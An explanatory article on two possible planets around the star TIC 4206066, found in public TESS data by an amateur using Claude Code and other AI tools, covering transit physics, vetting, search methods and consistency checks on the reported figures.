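# Two possible planets around the star TIC 4206066, found by an amateur using Claude Code

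## What happened, and what is a planet candidate?

In September 2026 Pavlo Rabtsevych, who lives in Spain and has no formal training in astronomy, used Claude Code and other AI tools to search public data from NASA's Transiting Exoplanet Survey Satellite (TESS), a space telescope that records the brightness of stars. He found that TIC 4206066, a star about 116 light-years from Earth, dims very slightly every 3.18 days, and that a second, less convincing dip recurs every 11.13 days. Planets passing in front of the star could cause both dips, but so could other things. As of early December 2026, no published work has validated or confirmed either signal as a planet, so both remain planet candidates.

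Wright (2026), in *Did Claude Help an Amateur Astronomer Discover a New Planet?*, interviewed Rabtsevych for the technology site Gizmodo and describes him as a 28-year-old product manager with no telescope, only an internet connection and subscriptions to several AI tools. Other accounts call him an AI specialist or a hobby astronomer, labels that don't really conflict. He told Wright that until a couple of years ago his job meant building endless spreadsheets and working through data sets, so he was used to large tables of numbers, though not astronomical data.

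Gizmodo and his own account on the social network X spell his name Pavel Rabtsevich, while the journal *Nature* spells it Pavlo Rabtsevych.

The tools were Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and TypeSafe's Jev. Claude Code and Codex are coding agents. The user describes a task in ordinary language, and the AI writes code, runs it, reads the output and revises the code until it works.

### Timeline

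- 2018, 2020, and November 2025 to early January 2026: TESS records the brightness of TIC 4206066, along with that of a great many other stars.
- September 2026: Rabtsevych searches the most recent of these data sets, which covers more than 126,000 stars, and settles on this one. He then finds the 3.18-day dip in the two older data sets as well. The search and the tests that followed took about two weeks.
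- By early October: he sends a report to MIT, whose astronomers operate TESS, and asks for the telescope to observe the star when it next covers that part of the sky. The TESS project agrees.
- October 7: he announces the find on X with the words "I think I found a planet nobody knew existed", which PCWPlus' *A Claude Code segítségével felfedezhettek egy új bolygót*, a Hungarian news article, reproduces. In the same week he publishes the times at which the star should dim in November.
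- October 9: Gizmodo publishes Wright's article.
- October 31 to November 26: the scheduled period of the new TESS observations, with one brightness measurement every two minutes.
- November: *Nature* reports on the case.

Rabtsevych was more cautious elsewhere than in the line on X. In another post about the find, he wrote that things would get "a lot more serious" if the star dimmed on time in November, and promised to post the result if it didn't. He also told Wright that something other than a planet might be causing the pattern.

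### What TESS records

NASA launched TESS in 2018 to look for exoplanets, which are planets outside the solar system. The telescope repeatedly measures the brightness of stars, and astronomers look for small changes, because the planets are far too faint and too close to their stars for TESS to photograph.

TESS observes the sky one patch, or sector, at a time, usually spending about four weeks on each. The sector list that accompanies MIT's *TESS Input Catalog* has sectors 1 to 13 in the first year and 14 to 26 in the second, or one every four weeks. (The "TIC" in TIC 4206066 stands for this catalogue, and the digits are the star's entry number.) Some sectors take longer. Sector 98, which produced the data Rabtsevych searched, ran from November 2025 into early January, according to Wright's dates.

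A sector lasts about four weeks, which limits how many times TESS can see a planet pass in front of its star. In that time, an object that orbits every 3.18 days passes eight or nine times, and one that orbits every 11.13 days passes two or three times. A planet with a year as long as Earth's would most likely not pass at all. TESS has now observed most of the sky repeatedly, which gives it more chances to see these passes.

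Each star's measurements form a light curve, a plot of its brightness over time. For a quiet star, this is a nearly flat line with some scatter. When a planet passes in front of the star, an event called a transit, it blocks a little of the light, so the line drops, stays low until the planet has passed, and rises again. According to PCWPlus, the dip that repeats every 3.18 days lasts about two hours. With one measurement every two minutes, each dip would contain around sixty points.

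Most planets never pass in front of their stars as seen from Earth, because a transit requires an orbit almost exactly edge-on to us. Only about one in 215 randomly placed distant observers could see Earth transit the Sun. The odds are much better for planets that orbit close to their stars, which is one reason transit surveys find so many of them.

How far the line sinks depends on the relative sizes of the planet and the star. From a great distance both are discs. The fraction of light lost, called the transit depth, is the area of the small disc divided by the area of the large one, and since both areas contain the same factor of pi, that leaves:

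depth = (planet radius / star radius)²

Earth's radius is about 6,371 km and the Sun's about 695,700 km. The ratio is 0.00916, and its square is 0.000084, so Earth crossing the Sun would remove about 84 parts per million (ppm) of the sunlight. Jupiter would remove about 1 percent, or 10,000 ppm. (The formula treats the star as a uniformly bright disc. Real stars look dimmer toward the edge, so real depths differ a little.)

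A dip's depth depends on the square of the planet's width, so a modest difference in width makes a large difference in depth. Rabtsevych calculated that the planet behind the 3.18-day dip, if there is one, would be a little over 1.4 times as wide as Earth. In front of a star the size of the Sun, a planet 1.4 times as wide as Earth would cause a dip of roughly 165 ppm, about twice as deep as Earth's. TIC 4206066 is somewhat smaller than the Sun, so the dip would be somewhat deeper.

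The depth of a dip depends on the star's size as much as the planet's. Tripp (2026), in *A Sub-Earth-Sized TESS Planet Candidate*, reports a dip of 365 ppm, more than four times what Earth would cause by crossing the Sun, and attributes it to an object only 0.70 times as wide as Earth. The dip is deeper because the star, GJ 774 A, is a red dwarf much smaller than the Sun. Calculating a planet's size from the depth therefore requires the star's radius, and any error in that radius causes an equal percentage error in the planet's.

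The depth of the dips in a light curve therefore gives a possible planet's size relative to its star, and the spacing between them gives the length of its year. A light curve normally doesn't show the planet's mass, which is a large part of why even a clean dip isn't enough to confirm a planet.

### From a dip to a planet

Software first searches light curves for dips that repeat. Each one it flags is called a signal, and most signals turn out not to be planets. Wanderers, a volunteer project that aims to use people's AI agents to analyse TESS data, lists the usual explanations as noise, stars eclipsing each other, and light leaking in from a neighbouring star. The project found 23 strong repeating signals in its first batch of 1,998 stars and ruled out all of them.

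This weeding is called vetting, and much of it is now routine. For example, the exoVetter package computes standard measures and plots for judging whether a signal looks like a transit (Cowing, 2026, *ExoVetter and a TESS Exoplanet Transit Search of Kepler Stars as Ground Truth*).

A signal that passes vetting is a planet candidate. NASA defines the term as a signal that is likely to be a planet but needs follow-up observations from other telescopes to confirm it. The TESS project keeps an official list of candidates, called TESS Objects of Interest, or TOIs. Tripp's isn't on that list, but no authority has to approve a signal before somebody calls it a candidate. The term can therefore mean anything from a signal that a team has examined for years to one that a single person has checked at home.

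The word "candidate" doesn't imply that an amateur did the work. NASA calls HD 137010 b a candidate in its *Discovery Alert*, even though it already has the kind of name that planets get. If HD 137010 b exists, it may be rocky and is a little bigger than Earth. Its star resembles the Sun and is about 146 light-years from us.

News coverage often drops the distinction. Wright's article, careful elsewhere, says a NASA model identified around 7,000 exoplanets in TESS data, but NASA's own account of the model, ExoMiner++, describes them as 7,000 candidates. According to Wright, astronomers have confirmed just over 1,000 TESS candidates. The headline of Carballeda (2026), *Depuis son bureau avec l'aide de l'IA*, says that Rabtsevych "has just discovered a new planet", which was wrong on the evidence available in October.

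A candidate's status can be upgraded in two ways. One is validation, a statistical argument. Astronomers list the other things that could produce the same dip and work out how probable each one is for this star, usually using sharper images, spectra and observations from the ground. If the total probability of these alternatives is very low, commonly less than 1 percent, they call the planet validated. At that stage, nobody has measured its mass or detected it by a second method. The University of Warwick's *AI approach uncovers dozens of hidden planets* describes a batch of planets that a system called RAVEN validated from TESS data, some of which orbit their stars in less than a day.

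The other is confirmation, which takes independent evidence that the object exists and is a planet. This evidence is usually a measurement of its mass. A planet's gravity pulls its star back and forth as it orbits, which shifts the star's spectrum slightly, and a heavier planet shifts it more. Mass is useful because size alone can't always distinguish a planet from a star. The smallest stars are about as wide as Jupiter, so a Jupiter-sized dip could come from a star. TOI-4465 b is only about 25 percent larger than Jupiter, but its mass is nearly six times Jupiter's, according to Unistellar, whose network of observers took part in the work. That is heavy for a planet but far too light for a star. Small planets often shift the spectrum too little to measure, so many of them never get past validation.

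Catalogues also blur the distinction between validated and confirmed planets. The NASA Exoplanet Archive's *TIC 206466666 Overview* labels one planet of 2.15 Earth radii a "Confirmed Planet" and cites the RAVEN work, so the label seems to rest on validation. "Confirmed" in a catalogue therefore doesn't always mean that anyone has measured the planet's mass.

Many candidates are never confirmed or ruled out. Kevin Hardegree-Ullman, a research scientist at the NASA Exoplanet Science Institute, told Wright that this is because there are so many candidates, astronomers compete for time on a limited number of telescopes, and some stars are too faint to follow up with existing instruments.

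### False alarms and false positives

A candidate can turn out to be a false alarm or a false positive. A false alarm is a signal produced by noise or the instrument when the star never actually dimmed. A false positive is a real dimming caused by something other than a planet orbiting the target star. The classic example is an eclipsing binary, a pair of stars that orbit each other and periodically block each other's light. If the pair appears close to the target in the sky, its light can mix with the target's, making a deep eclipse look like a shallow transit.

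In a paper on the GJ 774 candidate, Tripp estimates the two risks separately, and they differ greatly. The probability of a false alarm is below 3 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Part of the evidence that the signal is real is that TESS observed the star again in 2026, and the dip appeared at the times predicted from the earlier data. Tripp also scrambled the timing of the 2026 data in 105 ways to test whether chance could produce a dip as deep, and none of the scrambled versions contained one.

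The probability of a false positive is 26 percent. GJ 774 is a pair of red dwarfs so close together on the sky that TESS can barely separate them, and most of that 26 percent is the possibility that the planet orbits the other star. It would still be a planet, but it counts as a false positive because it wouldn't orbit the star Tripp thinks it does, and its size would be different. Tripp states that the candidate is not validated.

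More data of the same kind help much more with ruling out noise than with ruling out an eclipsing binary. Noise is unlikely to produce dips at regular intervals, so each further dip that arrives on time makes a false alarm less likely. But an eclipsing binary produces dips as regular as a planet's. Rabtsevych's detection of the 3.18-day dip in the data from 2018 and 2020 was evidence that something really does dim the light recorded from TIC 4206066, and on-time dips in November would add to that evidence. Finding out whether the cause is a planet takes different tests, most of them with other telescopes.

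## How did Rabtsevych and the AI tools get from 126,000 stars to one?

Most of the public account of the search comes from what Rabtsevych told Wright in an interview. He gave the size of the search, the time it took and the names of the tools, but said little about the method. Transit searches follow a standard procedure, so it's possible to explain what a program has to do to pick one star out of 126,000, though his programs may have worked differently.

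### The data

The dates Wright gives for the data match those in MIT's *Observation Sector 98*, which lists observations from November 9 to January 5. Most sectors last two of the telescope's orbits around Earth, but sectors 97 and 98 each last four, or roughly eight weeks, according to STScI, the institute that hosts the public archive of TESS data.

TESS collected 55.94 days of science data in the sector, according to NASA's *Sector 98*. If it measured the star throughout, an object with a period of 3.18 days would have passed in front of the star 17 or 18 times, and one with a period of 11.13 days about five times. In a sector of ordinary length, TESS would have caught about half as many passes.

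Rabtsevych counted fewer dips than this arithmetic suggests. He says he identified 23 in the data sets from 2018, 2020 and 2025, according to Darth Sahara (2026), in *Claude Code помог найти возможную экзопланету в архиве NASA*, an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. If the two older data sets cover one ordinary sector each, the three together should contain more than thirty. Gaps in the measurements could explain the difference, or he may have counted only the clearest dips.

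The figure of 126,000 stars also comes from Rabtsevych, and Wright doesn't say how Rabtsevych chose them. TESS takes two-minute measurements of no more than about 20,000 stars in a sector, so most of the light curves probably came from full-frame images, which TESS takes of its whole field of view every few minutes. Several teams extract light curves from these images and publish them in bulk, and Rabtsevych most likely used one of those collections.

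At one measurement every 200 seconds, the rate TESS adopted for full-frame images in 2022, each star would have about 24,000 measurements, and the whole search would have covered about three billion. A chatbot can't find patterns by reading that many numbers, so ordinary software has to do the searching. An AI tool mainly helps by writing that software, running it and interpreting the results.

### What each tool did

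According to Wright, Rabtsevych gave the data to Claude Code, Codex and Jev, told them to look for dimming that could indicate planets, and repeatedly narrowed down a list of candidates. Wright doesn't say which tool did what in this search. Only Claude Code has a separately reported task. After Rabtsevych had settled on the star, it ran the 74 tests with which he tried to disprove the planet.

Jev is an odd choice for this work. Diogo Almeida, who founded TypeSafe and previously worked on the research behind ChatGPT, presents it in *Introducing System One Models and Jev* (2026) as a model that makes quick decisions for other software. Jev doesn't write text. A program sends it a description of a situation and some questions, and it returns answers with probabilities. *A deep dive into Jev, TypeSafe's System One model* (Copes, 2026) lists three kinds of question: yes or no, a choice from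 a list, and a position on a scale that the user describes. Almeida claims that Jev can't hallucinate, and it can't make up text, but it can still give a wrong answer.

Jev almost certainly didn't find the dips in the raw measurements, because searching for repeating dips requires arithmetic. TypeSafe's documentation warns that Jev cannot count, compare dates or do arithmetic, according to Botmonster Tech's *The Jev model writes no text and TypeSafe won't say how* (2026).

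It could have sorted them, though. If another program had already measured the dips and written a 500-token summary of each star (a token is a word or part of one), Jev could have answered a question about each summary, such as whether the signal looked more like a planet or a pair of stars. Botmonster Tech gives a price of $0.042 per million tokens and a response time of roughly 0.1 to 0.5 seconds. At those rates, going through all 126,000 summaries would cost less than $3 and take under 18 hours, even one at a time. This is only a guess at how somebody might use Jev in a planet search, but it would at least use the tool for something it does well.

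TypeSafe released Jev on September 14, so Rabtsevych can't have used it before then unless he had early access. Two weeks from that date would have taken him to September 28, nine days before he announced the find on X.

In two other news accounts, from PCWPlus and Darth Sahara, Rabtsevych first notices a star that dims every three days or so, and then uses the AI tools to check his idea. In Wright's account, the tools take part in the search itself. Wright's order is probably the right one, because Wright interviewed Rabtsevych, while the other two accounts relied on earlier news articles.

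### Did Claude Code find it?

PCWPlus suggests that if the new measurements support the idea, the discovery can be credited to Claude, along with an enzyme system that Anthropic had credited to it a few weeks earlier. The evidence for giving Claude that much credit is thin. Three tools took part in the search, and the published accounts don't show which of them first flagged TIC 4206066. The accounts do attribute the later testing to Claude Code, so there is better evidence that it tested the possible planets than that it found them.

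Rabtsevych told Wright that he himself planned the search, decided which tests to run, judged whether the results were strong enough and chose what to keep. He also says he didn't accept the models' first answers but "pushed them, round after round, to improve their own methods".

The last three words of that quotation imply that the methods came from the models. Somebody with no training in astronomy can reject a weak answer and ask for a better one, but is unlikely to know in advance how to remove the effect of starspots from a light curve or how strong a signal has to be before it's worth a second look. Most likely, he set the goal, kept going and made the decisions, and the models supplied the astronomy and the code. He says he couldn't have processed a data set of this size without them.

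Because he had less knowledge of his own to check the results with, his habit of checking one model's results against another's mattered more. The habit is sensible and should catch many programming mistakes and invented facts, but it works less well for errors the models share. If a telescope glitch caused a dip in the light curve, and Claude Code and Codex both analyze that curve with the same public package, both will find the dip and report the same period. Their agreement would show that the code worked but give little evidence about the star.

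The astronomer Kevin Hardegree-Ullman told Wright that people will probably go on using AI tools to "string together publicly available code" for planet searches and basic vetting. Astropy, a free astronomy library for Python, includes the standard transit search, and NASA lets anyone download ExoMiner++ to assess the signals a search finds. An AI agent that can use these packages can assemble a working search in an afternoon. The fair reading of "Claude Code found it" is therefore that a person directed AI agents, the agents probably wrote and ran fairly conventional software, and that software picked out the star.

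### How a standard search works

The following steps are the textbook procedure. Rabtsevych's programs may have used all of them, or some, or something else.

A search program starts by cleaning the light curves, because some measurements are bad for reasons unrelated to the star. In sector 98, light from Earth scattered into one of the telescope's four cameras near the start of each orbit, and moonlight sometimes affected two of them, according to NASA. The telescope also had to shed momentum from the spinning wheels that steer it, which can make it wobble briefly. It did this once per half-orbit, eight times in all. The program drops the affected measurements or gives them less weight. Errors that recur with every orbit of the telescope are especially troublesome, because they repeat on a schedule, as a planet's transits do.

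Next the program removes slow changes in brightness. A star with dark spots grows fainter and brighter over days as it rotates, often by far more than a small planet would dim it. A common way to remove these changes is to divide each measurement by the median brightness in a window of about a day around it. A two-hour dip fills only a twelfth of that window, so it hardly affects the median and remains after the division. In a three-hour window, the same dip would lower the median because it would fill most of the window, and the division would erase it.

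The program then folds the light curve, which means it picks a trial period, say 3.18 days, cuts the curve into pieces of that length and lays them on top of one another. If something dims the star every 3.18 days, all the dips land in the same place, whereas with the wrong trial period they land in different places and blur into the background.

The trial period has to be accurate, because over 17 orbits an error of two minutes adds up to 34 minutes, more than a quarter of a two-hour dip. Searching sector 98 for periods between half a day and 20 days, in steps small enough to keep this drift within half an hour, takes about 10,000 trial periods per star. For 126,000 stars, that makes more than a billion folds, which a desktop computer can do in days.

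At each trial period, the program checks whether the folded light curve contains a dip. The usual method is box least squares, which Géza Kovács, Shay Zucker and Tsevi Mazeh published in 2002. It fits a flat line with a box-shaped dip, which drops straight down, stays level and goes straight back up. The program tries many starting points and widths for this box. For each one, it sets the depth to the difference between the average brightness outside and inside the box, then adds up the squared distances between the measurements and the fitted line. The best box is the one with the smallest total, hence "least squares".

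(A real transit has sloping sides and a slightly rounded floor. For a shallow dip in noisy data the difference is too small to matter much, and boxes are quick to calculate.)

### Why folding reveals shallow dips

The quality of a fit depends on how deep the dip is compared with the noise. The average of *n* measurements is more precise than a single one by a factor of √*n*, provided their errors are independent. So the signal-to-noise ratio of a dip is:

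signal-to-noise = (depth / noise of one measurement) × √(number of measurements inside the dip)

Fitting a box instead of a flat line reduces the sum of the squared distances between the data and the fit. If the dip takes up only a small part of the light curve, this reduction divided by the square of the noise is very nearly the square of the signal-to-noise ratio. The box that fits best is therefore also the one with the highest signal-to-noise ratio.

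Suppose a transit dims a star by 200 ppm for two hours, and the light curve has a measurement every 200 seconds, each typically off by 480 ppm. Nobody would notice the dip by eye, because the noise is more than twice its depth. Averaging the 36 measurements taken during the transit reduces the noise by a factor of 6, to 80 ppm, so the signal-to-noise of one transit is 200 / 80 = 2.5. Noise alone often produces dips of that size.

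Folding puts more transits into the average:

| Transits folded together | Remaining noise (ppm) | Signal-to-noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 40 | 5.0 |
| 8 | 28.3 | 7.07 |
| 17 | 19.4 | 10.3 |

With eight transits, about as many as an ordinary sector would contain at this period, the signal-to-noise ratio rises from 2.5 to 7.07. With the 17 transits in sector 98, it passes 10. Doubling the ratio always takes four times as many transits. In practice, leftover variations in the starlight and stray moonlight affect neighbouring measurements together, so averaging reduces the noise by less than a factor of √*n*.

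The official TESS search software usually uses a threshold of 7.1, so the eight-transit example would just miss it. Tripp reports that the candidate around GJ 774, the pair of red dwarfs, reached 7.95 in that software's search after TESS had observed the system in several sectors. More years of data give the software more transits to fold together, and Tripp notes that signals too weak for earlier searches cross the threshold as TESS accumulates data.

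The threshold has to be that high because the search tests so many combinations. With 10,000 trial periods and a new starting point every half hour, a program looking only for two-hour dips would test about 2.5 million combinations per star, or about 300 billion for the whole set. Normally distributed noise exceeds a ratio of 5 about once in 3.5 million tries, so 300 billion tries would produce around 90,000 chance hits, many of them near-duplicates. It exceeds 7.1 only about once in 1.6 trillion tries, which brings the expected number of chance hits below one. A 5-sigma signal is impressive in a single measurement but means little as the best result from 126,000 stars, so it would be useful to know what threshold Rabtsevych used.

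### From a ranked list to a short one

After the program ranks the stars by signal-to-noise, the checks begin. An easy one is whether the period is right. A dip that repeats every 3.18 days also shows up when the program folds the data at half or twice that period. At half the period (1.59 days), only every second piece contains a dip, which halves the average depth but doubles the number of measurements in the box. At twice the period (6.36 days), the dip keeps its full depth, but the box holds half as many measurements. In both cases, the signal-to-noise falls by a factor of √2, so a value of 7.07 at the right period drops to 5.0 at the wrong ones. The program keeps the period with the strongest signal and discards the others.

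Other checks remove obvious false positives. A dip of 20 percent is far too deep for a planet around a Sun-like star. If every other dip is deeper, the cause is probably two stars eclipsing each other. If hundreds of stars dim at the same moment, the cause is the telescope. It makes sense to run the easiest checks first, as Wanderers, the volunteer project for AI agents, does. It sets aside known planets, runs automated filters for pulsing stars and artefacts, and only then examines the images to see whether the target or a neighbour dimmed. Of 301 non-repeating dips in its first batch of stars, 23 reached the image check, and none passed. Professional systems also automate both the search and the vetting. RAVEN, for example, scans millions of stars for dips and vets what it finds, according to the University of Warwick.

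Wanderers reports 23 strong repeating signals among 1,998 stars, a little over 1 percent. The same rate among Rabtsevych's 126,000 stars would produce about 1,450. His stars and thresholds may have been quite different, so the real number could easily be several times larger or smaller. But the first pass probably left him with hundreds of signals or more, and most of the narrowing consisted of rejecting them. Which signals remained would then depend heavily on the rules for rejecting them and on how often he changed those rules between rounds.

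### What the public account leaves out

Wright describes a large search, several rounds of narrowing, and a second look at the remaining star in the data from 2018 and 2020. The news articles don't document the steps between the 126,000 light curves and that star. They don't name the search algorithm, which could have been box least squares or one of several alternatives. They also omit the range of periods Rabtsevych searched, the detection threshold, the number of signals left after each round, the code and the prompts.

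Of these, the code matters most. An agent given the same prompt twice will often write two different programs, so the prompts alone wouldn't let anyone repeat the search. A list of the rejected signals would be the next most important, because it would let an astronomer see whether Rabtsevych kept TIC 4206066 because it passed checks that the others failed, or because he happened to spend more time on it. Wright does link to the record with the predicted times for November, which is on Zenodo, a public repository for research data.

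Anyone can check the dip without repeating the search. The TESS data are public, and folding one star's light curve at 3.18 days takes a few lines of code and a few seconds. But the missing details about the search make it hard to say how many other planets it might have overlooked, or how likely it was to produce a convincing fluke.

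## What is known about the star and the two signals?

TIC 4206066 is about 116 light-years away and, in Wright's words, "a little smaller than our own Sun". The news coverage gives few figures for the two dips:

| | 3.18-day dip | 11.13-day dip |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | about 2 hours | not given |
| Depth | not given | not given |
| Size of the possible planet | a little over 1.4 Earth radii | not given |
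| Temperature of the possible planet | about 1,000 °F (540 °C) | not given |

Wright writes that the possible planet is about 1.4 times "bigger" than Earth, which could mean width or volume. Darth Sahara specifies the radius. (A planet with 1.4 times Earth's volume would be only 12 percent wider.)

A planet's temperature and the length and depth of its transits all depend on the star, so these figures can be checked against each other. They fit a star about 0.6 times as wide as the Sun quite well, but fit one only a little smaller than the Sun rather badly.

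### The star

The TESS Input Catalog has more than 1.5 billion entries, so a TIC number doesn't mean a star is unusual. If astronomers confirm a planet around TIC 4206066, its name will probably be the star's name plus the letter b, like TIC 206466666 b in the NASA Exoplanet Archive. The TESS catalogue also estimates the radius, mass and temperature of many stars, mostly from their colour, brightness and distance. Planet hunters usually start from these estimates, but neither Wright nor Darth Sahara quotes them for TIC 4206066 or mentions a companion star.

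The star's distance, 116 light-years, is probably the most reliable number reported for this system. It almost certainly comes from Gaia, a European space telescope that measured parallaxes, the small shifts in stars' apparent positions as the viewpoint moves around the Sun. A star at that distance has a parallax of about 28 milliarcseconds (a degree contains 3.6 million). For TIC 206466666, which is 3.6 times as far away, the archive gives a parallax of 7.79 milliarcseconds with an error of only 0.02.

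The star is probably somewhere around the constellations Eridanus and Orion, judging by when TESS observed it. These constellations are high in the south on winter evenings in the northern hemisphere. TESS points away from the Sun, and in 2018 it observed only the southern half of the sky. It covered this star that year and again between November 2025 and January 2026, and was scheduled to observe it again in November 2026.

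### How close and how hot?

Kepler's third law gives the size of an orbit from its period:

a³ = M × P²

Here *a* is the distance from the star in astronomical units (one unit is Earth's distance from the Sun, about 150 million km), *M* is the star's mass in solar masses and *P* is the period in years. A period of 3.18 days is 0.00871 years. For a star of 0.9 solar masses, *a* is 0.0409 astronomical units, or 6.1 million km, about a tenth of Mercury's distance from the Sun. Because the distance varies with the cube root of the star's mass, even a mass of 0.6 solar masses would only reduce it to 5.3 million km.

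The temperature follows from a balance between the starlight a planet absorbs and the heat it radiates. The planet catches light on an area the size of its disc, but radiates from its whole surface, which is four times as large. If it absorbs all the light and spreads the heat evenly, its equilibrium temperature is:

planet temperature = star temperature × √(star radius / 2a)

Both temperatures are in kelvins, and the star's radius and *a* have to be in the same unit. The planet's own size cancels out.

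If "a little smaller than our own Sun" means 0.85 solar radii, 0.9 solar masses and a surface temperature of 5,300 K, the square root is 0.220 and the planet's temperature is about 1,170 K, or 1,640 °F. Rabtsevych predicted 1,000 °F, which is only about 810 K.

A planet that reflects some of the light would be cooler, but reflecting 30 percent, as Earth does, would only cool it to about 1,070 K. To reach 810 K, it would have to reflect about 77 percent, roughly as much as cloud-covered Venus does. That's possible, but it would be an odd assumption about a planet nobody has seen.

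Wright calls the 1,000 °F a surface temperature, but the formula can't really give one. Venus has an equilibrium temperature of around 230 K, yet its thick atmosphere traps enough heat to keep the ground above 700 K. A similar atmosphere would make the possible planet even hotter, so it wouldn't explain the low figure.

### What kind of star fits?

Real stars make a better test than an invented one. IPAC, an astronomy centre at Caltech, lists a star with a temperature of 5,549 K and a radius 0.91 times the Sun's. Its giant planet orbits every 3.22 days at a distance of 10.66 times the star's radius. If the orbit took 3.18 days instead, the planet's temperature would be about 1,210 K.

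IPAC also lists a cooler star, with a temperature of 4,140 K and a radius 0.61 times the Sun's. Its planet orbits every 4.79 days at a distance of 16.84 stellar radii. By Kepler's third law, a 3.18-day orbit around the same star would be at 12.8 stellar radii. The temperature there would be about 820 K (1,010 °F), almost exactly what Rabtsevych predicts.

The table shows what a planet of 1.4 Earth radii on a 3.18-day orbit would look like around these two stars, the invented one and TIC 206466666. (For the last of these, the calculation assumes 0.72 solar masses.)

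| Star's radius (Sun = 1) | Star's temperature | Planet's temperature | Longest possible transit | Transit depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.91 | 5,549 K | 1,210 K (1,710 °F) | 2.3 hours | 197 ppm |
| 0.85 (invented) | 5,300 K | 1,170 K (1,640 °F) | 2.4 hours | 228 ppm |
| 0.67 (TIC 206466666) | 4,620 K | 940 K (1,230 °F) | 2.0 hours | 366 ppm |
| 0.61 | 4,140 K | 820 K (1,010 °F) | 1.9 hours | 446 ppm |

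The transit times come from simple geometry. In one period the planet travels the full circumference of its orbit, 2πa, and during a transit it travels at most the width of the star. The longest transit on a circular orbit therefore lasts about:

duration = (period / π) × (star radius / a)

The planet's width adds a minute or two to the transit. A planet that crosses above or below the middle of the star's disc follows a shorter path, so it takes less time to cross. The reported transit could therefore be a nearly central crossing of either of the two smaller stars or an off-centre crossing of either of the two larger ones. The reported duration, "about two hours", is too imprecise to show which.

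If the reported figures are right, though, the star can't be much smaller than 0.6 solar radii. Tripp's candidate has a temperature of 548 K and orbits its red dwarf every 4.23 days, with transits lasting 1.28 hours. If it orbited every 3.18 days instead, its temperature would rise only to about 600 K, and its transits would last less than 1.2 hours.

So the temperature suggests a star of about 0.6 solar radii, while Wright's description suggests a larger one. The smaller star is the better guess, because the temperature was presumably calculated from the star's catalogue values, while "a little smaller" is loose enough that a journalist might use it for either star. But Rabtsevych may have assumed a reflective planet or made a mistake, and the published figures can't rule that out.

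The star's brightness would show which radius is right. At 116 light-years, a star with 0.91 times the Sun's radius would have a visual magnitude of about 8, bright enough to see with binoculars. (Larger magnitudes mean fainter stars.) A star with 0.61 times the Sun's radius would give off about a seventh as much light, a larger share of it infrared, and would have a visual magnitude of about 11. An error in the distance couldn't plausibly explain a difference of three magnitudes.

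The depth of the dips would also show which stellar radius Rabtsevych used, since he must have combined the two to get a planet of 1.4 Earth radii. A depth of about 200 ppm would mean he used 0.91 solar radii, and about 450 ppm would mean he used 0.61. If he used 0.91 but the star's radius is really 0.61, the planet would be slightly smaller than Earth. If he used 0.61 but the radius is really 0.91, it would be more than twice as wide as Earth.

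Either depth is tiny compared with that of a signal that is easy to detect. *TASSIE* (2025), a search for exoplanets from Tasmania, describes a candidate with almost the same period, 3.07 days, whose dips are about 1.5 percent deep and visible in the light curve without folding. The dips of TIC 4206066 are probably 30 to 80 times shallower.

### Why is the 11.13-day signal harder to establish?

The longer period is exactly 3.5 times the shorter one, to the precision of the published figures, so the same stretch of data contains 3.5 times fewer transits to average. Darth Sahara reports 23 dips in the data from 2018, 2020 and 2025. If they all belong to the 3.18-day signal, the same data should contain only six or seven dips at the longer period.

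A planet with an 11.13-day orbit would transit less often than one with a 3.18-day orbit, but it would move more slowly, so each transit would last about 1.5 times as long and contain more measurements. If both dips were equally deep, the 11.13-day signal would have about two-thirds of the signal-to-noise ratio of the 3.18-day one. To produce an equally strong signal, the outer planet would have to be about 1.2 times as wide as the inner one, or roughly 1.7 Earth radii.

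That calculation assumes well-behaved noise. With so few transits, a burst of stray light around one of them can noticeably change the average, and losing one or two to gaps in the data greatly weakens the detection. A single ordinary sector contains only two or three transits, which makes it very hard to check whether they look alike.

The ratio of 3.5 is also a reason for caution. Seven periods of 3.18 days and two of 11.13 days both come to 22.26 days, so if one 11.13-day dip coincided with a 3.18-day dip, every second one after it would too, or nearly so. A program folding the data at 11.13 days could then be picking up leftovers of the stronger signal. Alone, the leftovers would have only about a quarter of that signal's strength, so noise would probably have to strengthen them before they looked like a second planet. Search programs usually avoid the problem by removing the first planet's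 transits before they look for another, but Wright doesn't say whether Rabtsevych's did. The ratio may well be a coincidence, and it's easy to check whether any of the 11.13-day dips overlap with the 3.18-day dips.

The second planet, if it exists, would be 2.3 times as far from the star as the first, according to Kepler's law. It would be about a third cooler in kelvins, at roughly 540 K (510 °F) if the star's radius is 0.61 times the Sun's, or 790 K (970 °F) if it is 0.91 times.

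The outer planet's orbit would also have to line up more precisely with our view. If it were in the same plane as the inner planet's orbit, the outer planet would pass 2.3 times as far above or below the centre of the star's disc. If the star's radius is 0.91 times the Sun's, a two-hour transit means the inner planet crosses so far from the centre that an outer planet in exactly the same plane would miss the star. But a tilt of about half a degree between the orbits would be enough for the outer planet to cross the star, and tilts of that size are common, so the geometry is only weak evidence against a second planet.

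### What kind of planets would they be?

A planet of 1.4 Earth radii would be a super-Earth, a loose term for planets larger than Earth but much smaller than Neptune, which is nearly four times as wide as Earth. The solar system has none, but they are common around other stars. Among planets with measured masses, most of those smaller than about 1.6 Earth radii seem to be rocky. This one would be hot enough to melt lead at any of the temperatures in the table, and the star's gravity would almost certainly have slowed its rotation until one side always faced the star.

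Size alone doesn't show what a planet is made of. With roughly Earth's mix of rock and iron, a planet 1.4 times as wide as Earth would have about 3.5 times its mass. If half of it were water, it could be just as wide with about 1.6 times Earth's mass. Water-rich planets are a serious possibility around small stars. *Discovery of a transiting hot water-world candidate orbiting Ross 176* (Geraldía-González, Orell-Miquel and colleagues, 2025) describes a candidate around a star of 0.57 solar radii, slightly smaller than the star that best fits Rabtsevych's temperature.

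A rocky planet and a half-water planet of the same width would cause identical transits, so telling them apart takes a mass measurement.

Nobody has published a size for the body behind the 11.13-day dip, so even less is known about it. TIC 206466666 b, which has a somewhat shorter orbit of 9.1 days, is 2.15 times as wide as Earth, and planets of that size usually have a deep layer of gas or a lot of water. A small planet close to the star with a larger one farther out would be a familiar arrangement. *TESS Investigation -- Demographics of Young Exoplanets (TI-DYE) III* (2025) reports a super-Earth orbiting inside the larger planets already known around TOI-2076, a star of about 0.77 solar radii.

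## How strong is the evidence that the dips are real?

The 3.18-day dip is probably a real dimming, mainly because Rabtsevych found it in data from three different years. The evidence for the 11.13-day dip is much weaker. It's hard to be more exact because the news coverage gives no signal-to-noise ratio for either dip and describes only one of the 74 tests that Rabtsevych ran with Claude Code to try to disprove his hypothesis.

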